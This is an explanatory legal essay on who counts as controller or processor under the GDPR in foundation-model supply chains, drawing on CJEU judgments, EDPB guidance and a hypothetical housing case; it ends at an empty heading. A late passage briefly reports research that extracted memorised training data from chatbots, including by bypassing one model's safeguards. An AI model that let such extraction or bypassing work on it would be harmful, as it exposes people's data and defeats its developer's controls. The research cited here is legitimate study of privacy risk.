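# Controllers and Processors in Foundation Model Supply Chains

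## The legal roles and the companies in the supply chain

Data-protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. In the European Union its central statute is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, and the United Kingdom has kept a version of it since leaving the EU. Most of the law's duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer fall on the processor, which acts on the controller's instructions.

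The GDPR took these roles unchanged from a 1995 directive, so they predate foundation models. A foundation model is trained on broad data, and companies can adapt it to many tasks. The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model". One company may train the model, another may run it on its servers and sell access, a third may build a product on it, and a fourth may use that product to process its customer records. Any of them may handle personal data. Each company's duties to the people whose data it handles depend on its role, and the company with the duty cannot always change what the model does.

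### The roles in the GDPR

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, personal data is any information about a person whom someone has identified or could identify. The law calls that person the data subject. A name, location data or an online identifier can identify someone. The definition covers false statements about a named person as well as true ones, which matters for models that produce fluent errors. Processing covers practically anything an organisation can do with such data, from collection and storage to use, disclosure and erasure.

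The controller is the party that, alone or with others, "determines the purposes and means" of the processing. The main guide to that phrase is *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The EDPB reads purposes and means as the why and the how of the processing. Only the controller may decide the essential means: which data to use, about whom, for how long, and who may see them. A processor may decide more practical matters, such as the choice of software or the detailed security measures. For example, an employer that tells a payroll firm whom to pay, how much and by what date is the controller, and the payroll firm remains a processor even though it picks its own software. A company can be a controller without having access to the data, and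 even if it wrongly believes that it handles no personal data.

A processor is a separate entity that processes personal data on the controller's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract between the two that limits the processor to acting on documented instructions. If the processor decides the purposes and means of processing itself, it breaches the law and counts as a controller for that processing.

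Processors often hire other processors, as when a software vendor sends requests to a model company's servers. The second firm is usually called a sub-processor, although the GDPR uses only the term "another processor". The first processor needs the controller's written authorisation, which may be specific or general. Under a general authorisation, it must announce any new sub-processor and give the controller a chance to object. The EDPB accepts that silence within the agreed period can count as approval. The sub-processor takes on the same obligations in substance, but the first processor remains liable to the controller for the sub-processor's performance.

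Joint controllers are two or more parties that together determine the purposes and means of the same processing. They can do this through a common decision or through what the EDPB, drawing on judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, calls converging decisions. Decisions converge when each party decides for its own reasons, the decisions complement each other, and the processing could not happen without both. Commercial benefit alone is not enough, so a firm that only earns a fee and has no purpose of its own for the data is a processor. Joint controllers need not share responsibility equally, but Article 26 requires them to agree openly on who does what. It also lets data subjects exercise their rights against any of them, whatever they have agreed.

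UK law matches on all these points. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the UK's amended version of the EU text, repeats the definitions of personal data, processing and processor, and adds only a cross-reference to the Data Protection Act 2018 to the definition of controller. Its chapter *Controller and processor* keeps the rule on joint controllers, and its Article 28 differs from the original mainly in that it refers to domestic law instead of EU law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added provisions on research and consent to the definitions but did not change the roles.

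The EU's 2016 definition of personal data still applies, but the European Commission has proposed changing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) urged legislators to reject the change because it would significantly narrow the concept (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Member-state governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's official notice, *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position keeps the existing definition. The European Parliament has yet to agree its position. *Digital Omnibus*, a page from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports a pause in Parliament's talks after a split inside the largest party group.

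### One operation at a time

The EDPB treats these roles as functional concepts, so a party's role depends on what it actually does in each situation and cannot be negotiated. A contract is still evidence, and its description of the parties can be accepted if nobody has reason to doubt it. But a party that decides why and how to process the data is a controller even if the contract calls it a processor.

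The assessment is also made separately for each processing operation or set of operations. When the payroll firm passes payment details to a bank, the firm is still a processor, but the bank is a controller because it decides which data it needs and how long to keep them. A marketing agency may hold a client's customer list as a processor and become a controller when it uses the list to develop its own business. Operations that look unconnected when viewed individually may serve one joint purpose, so the EDPB wants the whole chain checked before anyone concludes that each company is responsible only for its own operations.

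The *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation text and not final guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies the rule to a hypothetical AI developer. The developer is a controller while it collects training data and trains the model. When it runs a customised version for a business customer, it may be that customer's processor if the customer has meaningful influence over the main decisions; otherwise the two are probably joint controllers. To train its next model on what people typed into the customer's version, the developer needs to be a controller, because later training is a separate purpose. One company could therefore be a controller, a processor or a joint controller at different points in what the customer might well regard as a single service.

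Standard products fit these roles awkwardly. The EDPB gives the example of a cloud storage company that offers every customer the same non-negotiable terms. The customer is still the controller, since it chose the service for its own purposes, and the storage company is a processor as long as it keeps the data solely on the customer's behalf. Yet the EDPB also expects the controller to receive a detailed description of the service, approve the way the processing works and request changes where necessary. A foundation model is much harder to describe than storage, and the ICO finds that many customers of hosted models lack the information, expertise or resources to exercise that kind of control. Perhaps the central dispute about these roles in AI is whether choosing a product is enough to make the customer alone responsible for what it does.

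### From training data to the end user

Training runs large amounts of data through a model and gradually adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the data better. The weights determine how the model responds to any input. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on narrower data, such as a firm's past correspondence with customers. Inference is the use of a trained model to produce an answer, and it ordinarily doesn't change the weights. Companies can also add an output filter, which checks or blocks the model's answers without changing the weights.

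Many businesses use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's and receive the results. The full chain from training data to answer then has six links.

| Party | What it does | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Collects, licenses or publishes material for training | The content of that material |
| Developer | Selects the data and trains the foundation model | The training data and the weights |
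| API provider | Runs the model on its servers and sells access | Filters and settings on its servers; the weights too, if it is also the developer |
| Software vendor | Builds a product that sends requests to the model | Standing instructions, attached documents, its own filters, the choice of model |
| Deployer | Uses the model or product for its own ends | The data it puts in, any settings the vendor offers, whether to keep the product |
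| End user | Asks the question and reads the answer | The wording of the question, and how far to rely on the answer |

Real chains are often shorter, because one company fills several rows. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) sorts them by who builds the system. An organisation may build it in-house, rely on another company's API, or have a system built or fine-tuned for it. For data protection, sorting chains by how the developer brings the model to market is at least as useful, because that determines who holds the weights and whose computers run inference.

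When the developer offers its own chatbot directly to the public, it trains the model, runs it and designs the product. The ICO expects the developer to be a controller for much of the processing at every stage.

With hosted access through an API, the weights stay on the provider's servers and business customers see only requests and answers. The legal roles are most contested in this arrangement. Companies have tended to describe the customer as the controller and the model company as the processor, but the ICO suspects that joint controllership would often be more accurate.

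Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A recipient can run the model on its own computers, fine-tune it and remove its safeguards without the developer's involvement, so the ICO would probably treat the recipient as a separate controller. The ICO prefers the term "open-access" to "open-source" here, because developers publish different components under different conditions and few publish them all. It also points out that publication is irreversible. A developer can correct a hosted model for all its customers at once, but it cannot recall copies it has released.

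### The tenant and the conviction

In a hypothetical case, a housing association buys an AI assistant for its staff from a software vendor. The vendor has not trained its own model. Its product sends each question, with extracts from the association's tenancy files, through an API to a foundation model. The developer that trained the model also runs it on its own servers, so it is the API provider too. Before a home visit, a housing officer asks the assistant for a summary of a named tenant. The summary wrongly includes a criminal conviction, although nothing in her file suggests she has one. The officer pastes the summary into the file.

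Under the contracts, the association is the controller, the vendor its processor and the developer a sub-processor. On those labels, the association must handle the tenant's complaint. It can delete the sentence from her file and warn its staff, but it cannot stop the model from producing the same sentence next week. The vendor can do more, for example by rewriting the product's standing instructions or adding an output filter that blocks statements about convictions. Only the developer can change the weights, but on paper it is two contracts away from the tenant and acts on instructions from companies that cannot know what it should change. The developer is a controller in its own right for the original training if the training data included personal data. But the data may have contained nothing about this tenant, in which case that role is of little use to her.

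The ICO observes that organisations that deploy a model are unlikely to control its training data and, by implication, its core behaviour, including its accuracy and any bias. Brown adds that small firms selling directly to customers may lack the power or access to deal with every risk, and argues that whoever spots a fault needs a way to report it up the chain to the supplier best placed to fix it. In the tenant's case, such a channel exists only if the association, the vendor and the developer have set one up.

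The same gap affects safety. Many products can be built on one foundation model, so a fault in its weights can appear in all of them. If each deployer has a separate duty to deal with the fault, the result may be hundreds of local patches while the model itself goes unrepaired. The ICO warns that deployers, who are often the only named controllers at that stage, may fail to identify or manage the risks. It also says that large models show behaviour nobody planned during training, and that developers may be unable to guarantee to their customers what a model will do. Moving the duty to the developer would give it to the company better placed to change the weights, but that company still might not be able to fix the fault.

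Data-protection law can help with only part of this. Its subject matter limits it more than geography does. Article 3 of the GDPR extends the law to companies outside the Union that process personal data in connection with offering goods or services to people there, but Article 2 confines it to the processing of personal data and excludes what individuals do in purely personal or household activities. Suppose the same assistant gave the housing officer dangerous instructions for relighting a gas boiler. The fault might lie in the same weights and do far worse harm, but the answer would contain no information about any identifiable person, so the GDPR would not require anyone to correct it.

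## How courts decide who is a controller

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has final authority over what "controller" means in EU law. Usually, a national court refers the question to the CJEU and then decides its own case in line with the answer. Other national courts facing the same issue must also follow that answer. The most relevant judgments concern a search engine, a Facebook page, door-to-door preaching, a "Like" button, a pandemic app, an advertising standard and a classified-ads site. None of them concerns a foundation model, so applying them to a model company requires arguing by analogy.

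Four of these judgments, from 2014 to 2019, interpret the 1995 directive, but the Court still relies on them under the GDPR. CJEU judgments given after 31 December 2020 do not bind UK courts, though the courts may have regard to them (Woods, 2025, *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*). The three most recent of these judgments, including the most demanding, are therefore only persuasive in the UK. A plan to end the binding force of the earlier ones never took effect.

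### A search engine and other people's pages

Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, found that a Google search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to recover social security debts, and he wanted the links removed. Google argued that it could not be a controller, because its software indexed everything on the web without separating out personal data, and because it neither knew of the data nor controlled it. The Advocate General, who gives the Court an independent and non-binding opinion before it rules, largely agreed. Jääskinen (2013), in *Opinion of Advocate General*, reasoned that a company offering a tool for locating information does not control what others have published, and that a controller must be aware that it is handling personal data as such.

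The Court rejected both points in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014). Google decided the purposes and means of its own activity, which was separate from the publishers' activity of putting the pages online. It made no difference that the software handled personal data like any other data and left it unaltered. The Court also noted that a search on a person's name gives anyone a structured overview of that person, assembled from pages many users would never have found. Excluding Google from the definition of controller would defeat the definition's aim of "effective and complete protection". Google remained responsible even if publishers had not used exclusion codes to keep search engines away from their pages.

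The Court added that a search engine operator must meet the law's requirements "within the framework of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities". That phrase affects how much a controller must do, but not whether a company is a controller. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019), the Court relied on it to hold that search engine operators need not check every page for sensitive data before indexing it, but must assess a page when the person concerned asks them to remove the link.

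A developer would struggle to distinguish itself from Google when it gathers web pages to train a model. It cannot rely on having collected everything indiscriminately, or on the publishers' failure to block its crawler, because Google lost on both points. The comparison is weaker once the model answers questions. A search engine can delete its link to a page that someone else wrote, but a model generates new text, often with no page behind it, and the developer may have nothing equivalent to delete. The reference to capabilities in *Google Spain* could help a developer that cannot make a particular correction, but the judgment does not settle whether a company may rely on a limitation that its own design created.

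### Control without access to the data

Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, a German education company, ran a Facebook "fan page" to promote its business. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about its audience. According to the barristers' chambers 5RB, the regional data protection authority ordered the company to deactivate the page because nobody had told visitors about the data collection. The company answered that Facebook was responsible for the processing.

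The Court held Facebook and the company jointly responsible, as its press release *Judgment in Case C-210/16* (2018) summarises. Nobody disputed that Facebook was a controller, since it mainly decided why and how to process visitors' data. But the company had taken part in those decisions by setting parameters, such as its target audience, that shaped the statistics Facebook compiled. The company did not need access to the underlying data to be a controller. The Court accepted, however, that merely using a social network does not make someone a controller.

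*Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat*, decided the following month, concerned paper notes that members of Finland's Jehovah's Witness community took about people they visited while preaching from door to door. The notes included names, addresses, beliefs and family circumstances. The Court held that the community could be a controller jointly with its members, even if it never saw the notes, because it had organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching, which served its own aim of spreading its faith. The Court also held that a controller need not act through written instructions. A party can be a controller if it "exerts influence over the processing of personal data, for his own purposes" and thereby helps to determine the purposes and means.

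Under the fan-page case, a company that buys a ready-made AI service and configures it for its own ends can be a controller even if it cannot inspect what the service does with the data. The case is less useful for judging the supplier's position, because Facebook was using visitors' data for its own advertising business and did not contest its role. Under the Finnish case, which bears on suppliers more directly, a model company cannot avoid being a controller merely by designing its systems so that no employee can read customers' requests. But the community in that case had organised the activity in which its members took the notes, and even kept maps dividing the territory among them, whereas a company that supplies a general-purpose model organises nothing comparable for its customers.

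### Responsibility for some operations only

If a party can be a controller through influence alone, without access to the data, then a party at one end of a long chain might be responsible for everything that happens at the other. The Court addressed this risk in *Fashion ID* (C-40/17, 2019). Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop, embedded Facebook's "Like" button in its website. The button automatically sent each visitor's IP address and browser data to Facebook (5RB, *Fashion ID GmbH & Co. KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV*), even if the visitor never clicked it and had no Facebook account.

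The shop had made the transfer possible by embedding the button, and it gained publicity for its goods on Facebook in return. The Court therefore held that the shop could be a joint controller for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook. It was not, in principle, a controller for what Facebook then did alone, as SCL's *CJEU rules that embedding Facebook "like" buttons …* (2019) notes. Its duties to inform visitors and obtain consent likewise covered only the collection and transfer.

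This is the main limit on the Court's broad definition, and it applies to both customers and developers in an AI supply chain. Suppose a model company keeps its customers' requests and later trains on them. A customer could be jointly responsible for sending the requests without being responsible for the training. Similarly, a developer that was a joint controller when its model produced the false conviction in the tenant's summary would not, on that basis alone, be responsible for the housing officer's decision to paste the summary into the tenant's file, because the association made that decision by itself.

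### An app nobody bought and a standard for consent

In 2020 Lithuania's health minister told the National Public Health Centre (NVSC) to arrange for an app that would register and monitor people exposed to COVID-19. A private company corresponded with the centre's staff about the app, including the questions it would ask. The company then built the app and released it in the app stores. The app's privacy policy named both the centre and the company as controllers. But the centre never obtained the funding or bought the app, and it contested the fine that Lithuania's data protection authority imposed on it.

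In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (C-683/21, 2023) the Court held that an organisation in the centre's position can be a controller if it took part in determining the purposes and means of the app's processing. It need not have processed any data itself, agreed to the specific operations or acquired the app. It avoids being a controller only if, before the release, it expressly objected both to the app being made available and to the resulting processing. The Court also confirmed that converging decisions are enough for joint control if each has a tangible effect on the purposes and means. The parties can be joint controllers without a formal arrangement, because the duty to make one arises only once they are joint controllers.

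The judgment matters most for organisations that have a model built or adapted for them. A hospital that specifies which patients a system should assess, and what it should record about them, may be a controller before it signs a contract. The judgment is weaker authority against the developer of a general-purpose model. The Lithuanian centre knew what the app was for and which group of people's data it would collect, whereas the developer may know neither.

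*IAB Europe* (C-604/22, 2024) is closer to the developer's situation. IAB Europe, a trade association for digital advertising, wrote a framework for recording whether internet users consent to the use of their data. Websites following the framework stored each user's choices as a coded string and shared it with advertising companies. The association did not have direct access to these strings. The Court held that a string is personal data if it can reasonably be linked to an identifier such as the user's IP address. It also held that the association could be a joint controller with its members when they recorded users' preferences.

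The framework's binding rules described in detail how members had to store and share the strings, and the association could suspend members that broke them. The association also had its own purpose, which was to promote its members' online advertising business. However, the Court refused to extend joint control automatically to later uses of the preferences by websites and others, such as targeting advertisements.

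Under the IAB Europe decision, a party can help determine the means of processing by writing rules for others in advance, even if it never handles the data. But a model developer's usage policy usually differs from IAB Europe's framework. A ban on illegal surveillance, for example, restricts what customers may do without prescribing which information about people they must record or how they must store it.

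### The advertisement on publi24.ro

On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia Digital. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her telephone number and photographs without her consent. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. The CJEU press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) describes the case's path through the Romanian courts. The first court awarded the woman €7,000, the second ruled for Russmedia because it merely hosted its users' content, and the third asked the CJEU for guidance.

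Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed treating Russmedia as only a processor of the personal data in advertisements, according to the CJEU's summary, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-492/23* (2025). The company would then have had no duty to check advertisements systematically before publication. In his view, it was a controller of the advertisers' registration data and had to verify their identity. It could also rely on EU law's liability exemption for hosts, provided its role remained neutral and purely technical.

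The Court took a different view in *X v Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (2025). It accepted that the advertiser had mainly decided the purposes and means of the publication, but held that Russmedia was a joint controller because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes. The Court gave weight to the terms of use, in which Russmedia reserved the right to use, distribute, reproduce and modify the content, to pass it to partners and to delete it without giving a reason. Russmedia therefore wasn't publishing solely on the advertisers' behalf. It had no part in the advertiser's malicious aim, but it was still a joint controller because its own aim was to make the information available online and exploit the publication.

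According to the Court, a marketplace operator helps determine the essential means of processing when it sets the parameters for distributing advertisements to an audience, or decides how they look, how long they stay up and under which headings they appear. Russmedia had also made unlawful publication easier by allowing anonymous advertisements. An operator cannot escape responsibility merely because it did not write the content.

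Before publication, the operator must use appropriate technical and organisational measures to identify advertisements containing sensitive data, which includes information about a person's health, religion or sex life. It must check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or that another legal exception applies. These duties arise if the operator knows, or ought to know, that such advertisements can appear on its site, even if it does not know about any particular one. A statement about someone's sex life counts as sensitive data even if it is false. The operator must also take security measures against unlawful copying, but the copying of an advertisement does not in itself prove those measures inadequate.

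Russmedia could not rely on the hosting exemption in the Electronic Commerce Directive, a law from 2000 that protects hosts from liability for user content they do not know is illegal. The directive excludes questions covered by data-protection law, so the Court held that it cannot limit duties under the GDPR. A host may still invoke the exemption against other kinds of claim. The Court added that the required checks do not amount to "general monitoring", which the directive forbids states to impose. Woods observes that the Court did not explain why, and that an operator may well have to scan everything to find the sensitive items. She also notes that the Digital Services Act, which has replaced the hosting exemption, does not repeat the directive's exclusion of data-protection questions. It is unclear whether that would change the result.

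Lawyers disagree about how far *Russmedia* reaches. A commentary on LexBlog reads it narrowly, as a result of unusually broad terms of use and the structure of one marketplace. Cisse and O'Connell (2026), in *EU – Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?*, find little in the reasoning that would limit it to advertisements, and expect the issue to return to the Court soon. Woods thinks the main uncertainty is how many of the listed factors an operator must meet. She thinks the Court presented them as alternatives, so any one might be enough. That reading would cover a great many online services, since few leave the arrangement of content entirely to their users.

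A company offering a model is more exposed than Russmedia in one respect, because its model generates part of the content. Russmedia's marketplace displayed words and pictures chosen by someone else. But the pre-publication duties are an imperfect fit for the false conviction in the tenant's summary. Criminal convictions fall under Article 10 of the GDPR, whereas the Court was discussing sensitive data under Article 9. The Court also stressed the danger of making data available to every internet user and losing control over copies, but only the association's staff could see the summary. A chatbot that publishes its answers on open web pages would be a closer match.

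### From judgments to a working test

The EDPB adopted the final version of its Guidelines 07/2020 in 2021, before the Lithuanian, IAB Europe and *Russmedia* judgments. The guidelines condense the earlier case law into steps that a company or regulator can apply to any service. The first step is to identify a specific operation, such as answering a request or storing it afterwards. The second is to determine who decided the operation's purpose and essential means. The EDPB, quoted by the National Law Review, describes essential means as "traditionally and inherently reserved to the controller". A processor may decide the non-essential means.

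Where more than one party took part in these decisions, the EDPB looks for a common decision or for converging ones. An important sign of convergence is that the parties' processing is "inextricably linked". Parties can be joint controllers even if their purposes are only closely linked or complementary, as when Fashion ID wanted publicity and Facebook wanted data. If the parties' decisions converge for only part of a chain, the parties are joint controllers only for that part.

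A supplier is not a joint controller merely because the processing could not happen without it. If that were enough, every indispensable supplier, such as a payroll firm, would be a joint controller. A supplier with no purpose of its own in the processing is only a processor.

Under the EDPB's guidelines, when an organisation uses a tool that another company developed for that company's own purposes, the two will likely have made a joint decision on the means of processing. The EDPB interprets *Fashion ID* this way, since the shop adopted a button that Facebook had designed to serve Facebook. But parties that share infrastructure remain separate controllers if each could carry out its processing without the other.

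### A design fixed before the customer arrives

The decisions that the test considers were split between the housing association and the developer. The association decided why to produce a summary, which tenant it would cover, which files to send and who could read the result. It is a controller because these decisions set the purposes and essential means. The developer had chosen the training data and fixed the weights long before, when it knew nothing about the tenant and had presumably never heard of the association.

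The developer arguably exercised control over means, because the way it trained the model led the model to introduce a conviction that was not in the file. The EDPB treats the choice of which personal data to process as an essential decision, and the association never chose to process a criminal record. If sorting advertisements under headings counted as determining essential means in *Russmedia*, determining how a system turns a file into statements about a person should arguably count at least as much. The customer can accept the design or go elsewhere, but it cannot negotiate changes to the weights. The ICO similarly considers that developers' early design decisions pre-determine much of what happens at deployment.

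A developer also does not escape being a controller just because it made its decisions before any data was processed. IAB Europe wrote its framework before any particular user visited a website, and the Lithuanian centre was involved before the app had collected anything. Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into a service from the moment they determine the means of processing. If early decisions did not count, a company could avoid responsibility by making all the important choices before it found customers.

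The opposing argument is that influence over means is not enough, because a controller also determines purposes. Each party in the Court's cases had an interest in the processing beyond supplying a tool. Google sold advertising alongside its search results, the religious community wanted to spread its faith, and Russmedia had reserved the right to exploit its users' advertisements. A developer that returns the summary, deletes the request and collects a fee has no comparable use for the tenant's data. In *Russmedia* the Court accepted that only a party acting for its own purposes can be a controller. One example, in the passage Woods quotes, was a marketplace that publishes data for commercial purposes going "beyond the mere provision of a service" to the advertiser.

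The text of the GDPR supports this reading. Recital 78, part of its preamble, mentions producers of products, services and applications separately from controllers, and says only that they should be encouraged to consider data protection in their designs. If the legislators had regarded design as control, producers would already have had a duty to do so. In his 2018 opinion in *Fashion ID*, Advocate General Michal Bobek suggested that if making the processing possible were enough, an internet access provider or even an electricity company might become a joint controller. A toolmaker that cannot foresee the people, the data or the purpose is in a somewhat similar position, even if its tool shapes the result far more than electricity does.

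A developer probably helps determine the means of processing. Its model does more than carry data from one place to another, and its choices can determine what a customer learns about a named person. But the Court has so far always looked for a purpose as well, and influence over the means does not show that the developer has one. Design alone is therefore unlikely to make a developer a controller for every later use of its model.

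The purpose need not be elaborate, however. In *Russmedia* the Court gave weight to what the terms of use allowed the company to do with the content, without requiring proof that it had used every right it had reserved. If a developer runs the model on its own servers and reserves the right to use customers' requests for research or product improvement, its contract may supply the purpose. A developer that binds itself to use the requests only for producing answers has a much stronger claim to be a processor. A developer that publishes its weights and never receives the requests processes nothing on the customer's behalf and may have no role in the later processing.

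This makes the test a poor guide to who can repair a model. Two developers could sell identical faulty models, and the one that claimed less control in its contract might owe the tenant fewer duties, even though both could change their model's weights equally well.

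## Training a model and passing it on

The company that selects the training material and trains the model is normally a controller under data-protection law. Roles are less clear once the company sells, publishes or hosts the trained model. If the weights still contain information about people, everyone who stores or copies them may have duties to those people. Otherwise, the GDPR applies to the training and to each later question and answer, but not to the model itself.

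### Who answers for scraped data

Developers collect much of their training text by web scraping, in which software visits public web pages and copies their contents. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover, among other topics, the roles of the companies involved. The board adopted this version on 7 July 2026 for a public consultation that ran until 30 October, so the text may still change.

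A developer that runs its own scraper is the controller because it decides what to collect and why. If it hires another firm to scrape, their roles depend on who makes those decisions. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) quotes the European Data Protection Board's warning that the organisation doing the scraping "is not necessarily the controller under the GDPR". A firm that follows the developer's documented instructions on sources and categories of data is generally a processor, and the developer is the controller. But if two organisations decide together to develop a model and agree on the collection criteria, they are joint controllers, even if one only scrapes and the other only trains.

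A developer may instead reuse a dataset that someone else has scraped. In principle, each company is then responsible for its own processing, so the original scraper is not responsible for the training, and the developer cannot assume that buying the dataset entitles it to use the data. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), a law firm's summary, suggests that buyers investigate how the dataset was created. The guidelines do not cover data brokers that scrape only to supply others.

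At this stage the party with the duty can also carry it out. PPC Land reports that the EDPB sees a developer's best opportunity to keep out unnecessary personal data as the point when it defines its collection criteria. The developer can exclude sites used mainly by children, or sites that object to scraping, and can later search the collected text for recognisable items such as telephone numbers. An untargeted crawler, which follows links without a fixed boundary, makes this harder because the developer may not know what it has gathered. After *Google Spain*, not knowing is unlikely to stop the developer from being a controller.

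The developer also needs a legal basis for the processing. The EDPB thinks consent will rarely work, since a scraper has no relationship with the people whose pages it copies, and expects private developers to rely mostly on "legitimate interests". A developer using this basis must identify a legitimate interest and show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest and that the rights and interests of the people concerned do not override it. In one of the board's examples, a company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator and adds no safeguards fails this test.

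Sensitive data is more difficult, because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing it unless a specific exception applies, and a large scrape will almost inevitably collect some. The EDPB suggests that *GC and Others*, the 2019 search-engine judgment, can help a developer that collects such data only incidentally and takes measures against its collection and spread. The ICO has been more cautious, warning organisations not to assume that search-engine case law will carry over to generative AI, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series*.

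The ICO's caution seems justified, because a model has no link to remove. In a passage PPC Land quotes, the EDPB accepts that "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten large developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to. Heaton (2026) reports in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that even then the ICO accepted that removing someone's details from a trained model was still an open problem.

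### The Italian decision against OpenAI

The main enforcement case on training came from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. In a decision announced on 20 December 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. The Garante found that OpenAI had used personal data to train the model without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not told people enough about how it used their data. It also found that the company had failed to report a March 2023 data breach and had no system for checking users' ages.

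These were breaches of a controller's duties, which the Garante applied to OpenAI as the company that had trained the model and offered the chatbot. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media telling users and non-users of ChatGPT how to object to the use of their data for training. The decision did not require OpenAI to retrain or delete a model. An objection can keep someone's data out of the next training run, but it has much less effect on a model that has already been trained.

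OpenAI appealed, and the Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026. The Garante had passed its file to the Irish authority because OpenAI had set up its European headquarters in Ireland during the investigation. The annulment removed the most prominent European penalty for training a language model on personal data and left developers and their customers more dependent on regulators' guidance.

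### Whether the weights hold personal data

Many trained models can state a politician's date of birth, even though nobody can look up a name in them as they could in a customer database. Kammeradvokaten's *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet og statslige dataanvarliges databeskyttelsesretlige forpligtelser* (2025), a legal opinion for the Danish state, explains how this works with the example of the Danish politician Lars Løkke Rasmussen.

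Before training, software cuts text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word but longer than a letter. A Danish question about Rasmussen's birthday becomes 14 tokens. The software converts the tokens into numbers, and training adjusts the model's weights until they express how likely tokens are to occur together in a given context. When a user asks for the birthday, the model generates a sequence of likely tokens, and the software turns them back into text. The answer contains his full name and the right date, although the model contains no copy of that sentence.

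Hamburg's data protection authority argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a July 2024 discussion paper, that language models store no personal data, so merely storing one does not process personal data. In a passage quoted by Kammeradvokaten, it reasoned that training converts personal data into "abstract mathematical representations" and loses the references to specific individuals. The model then creates each answer anew instead of retrieving it.

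On the Hamburg view, people's rights of access, correction and erasure do not cover the model itself, but they do cover the inputs and outputs of a system built on it. The developer must still train the model lawfully, but its failure to do so would not make a deployer's later use of the model unlawful.

The EDPB took a different position five months later, in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish authority had asked for the opinion because national regulators had no common view. According to the EDPB, some models are plainly not anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. Others may have "absorbed" personal data in their weights even though nobody designed them to reveal it. Data encoded in weights can still be personal, because information can relate to a person even if the connection is not immediately apparent.

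The board therefore asks what someone could get out of the model. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not.

Both must be insignificant "for any data subject", taking into account all the means the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include cost, time, available technology and who has access to the model. A model used only by a company's employees may need less testing than one open to the public.

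The word "probabilistic" in the EDPB's account of extraction matters because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a particular prompt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing someone's private telephone number. A single query will almost certainly fail, but the chance of getting the number at least once in 1,000 independent queries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Software can send that many queries cheaply, though the attacker would still need some way to tell the real number from the wrong ones.

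An output filter addresses only part of the test, because it may stop the number from reaching an ordinary user but does nothing against someone who has the weights and can run the model without it. The EDPB wants regulators to consider direct access to the model as well as queries. It also warns that a model's resistance to well-known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. A developer that cannot document its claim of anonymity may breach the GDPR's accountability rule, which requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance.

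Experiments support the EDPB's decision to examine a model's outputs. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, a 2021 study cited in the Opinion, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of verbatim passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, including names, telephone numbers and email addresses. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a prompt that made ChatGPT stop responding conversationally and emit training data at 150 times the normal rate. Training ChatGPT to behave well had made its memorised text harder to see but had not removed it.

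More recent measurements used books, which are easier to check than scattered personal details. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that the largest open-weight models they tested had not memorised most books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues published similar tests of commercial products. They extracted about 77% of the same novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without bypassing its safeguards, and nearly all of it from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing them. They obtained only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

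A famous novel appears in training data many times, so these figures are a poor estimate of how often a model memorises a private person's address from one forum post. But they show that memorisation can vary widely between models and between texts in the same model. A low average therefore cannot establish anonymity under a test that protects every data subject. Hamburg may have described the mechanism accurately, but whether a model retrieves or regenerates an address would make little difference to the person who lives there.

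Proving that a model has memorised nobody would not show that it is safe to ask about people, because the anonymity test does not cover every false statement. The EDPB recognises that someone may obtain inaccurate personal data about people in the training set. But if the training data contained nothing about the tenant in the earlier example, the weights could be anonymous with respect to her and the model could still invent her conviction. The summary would be personal data because it names her.

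### The same weights in different hands

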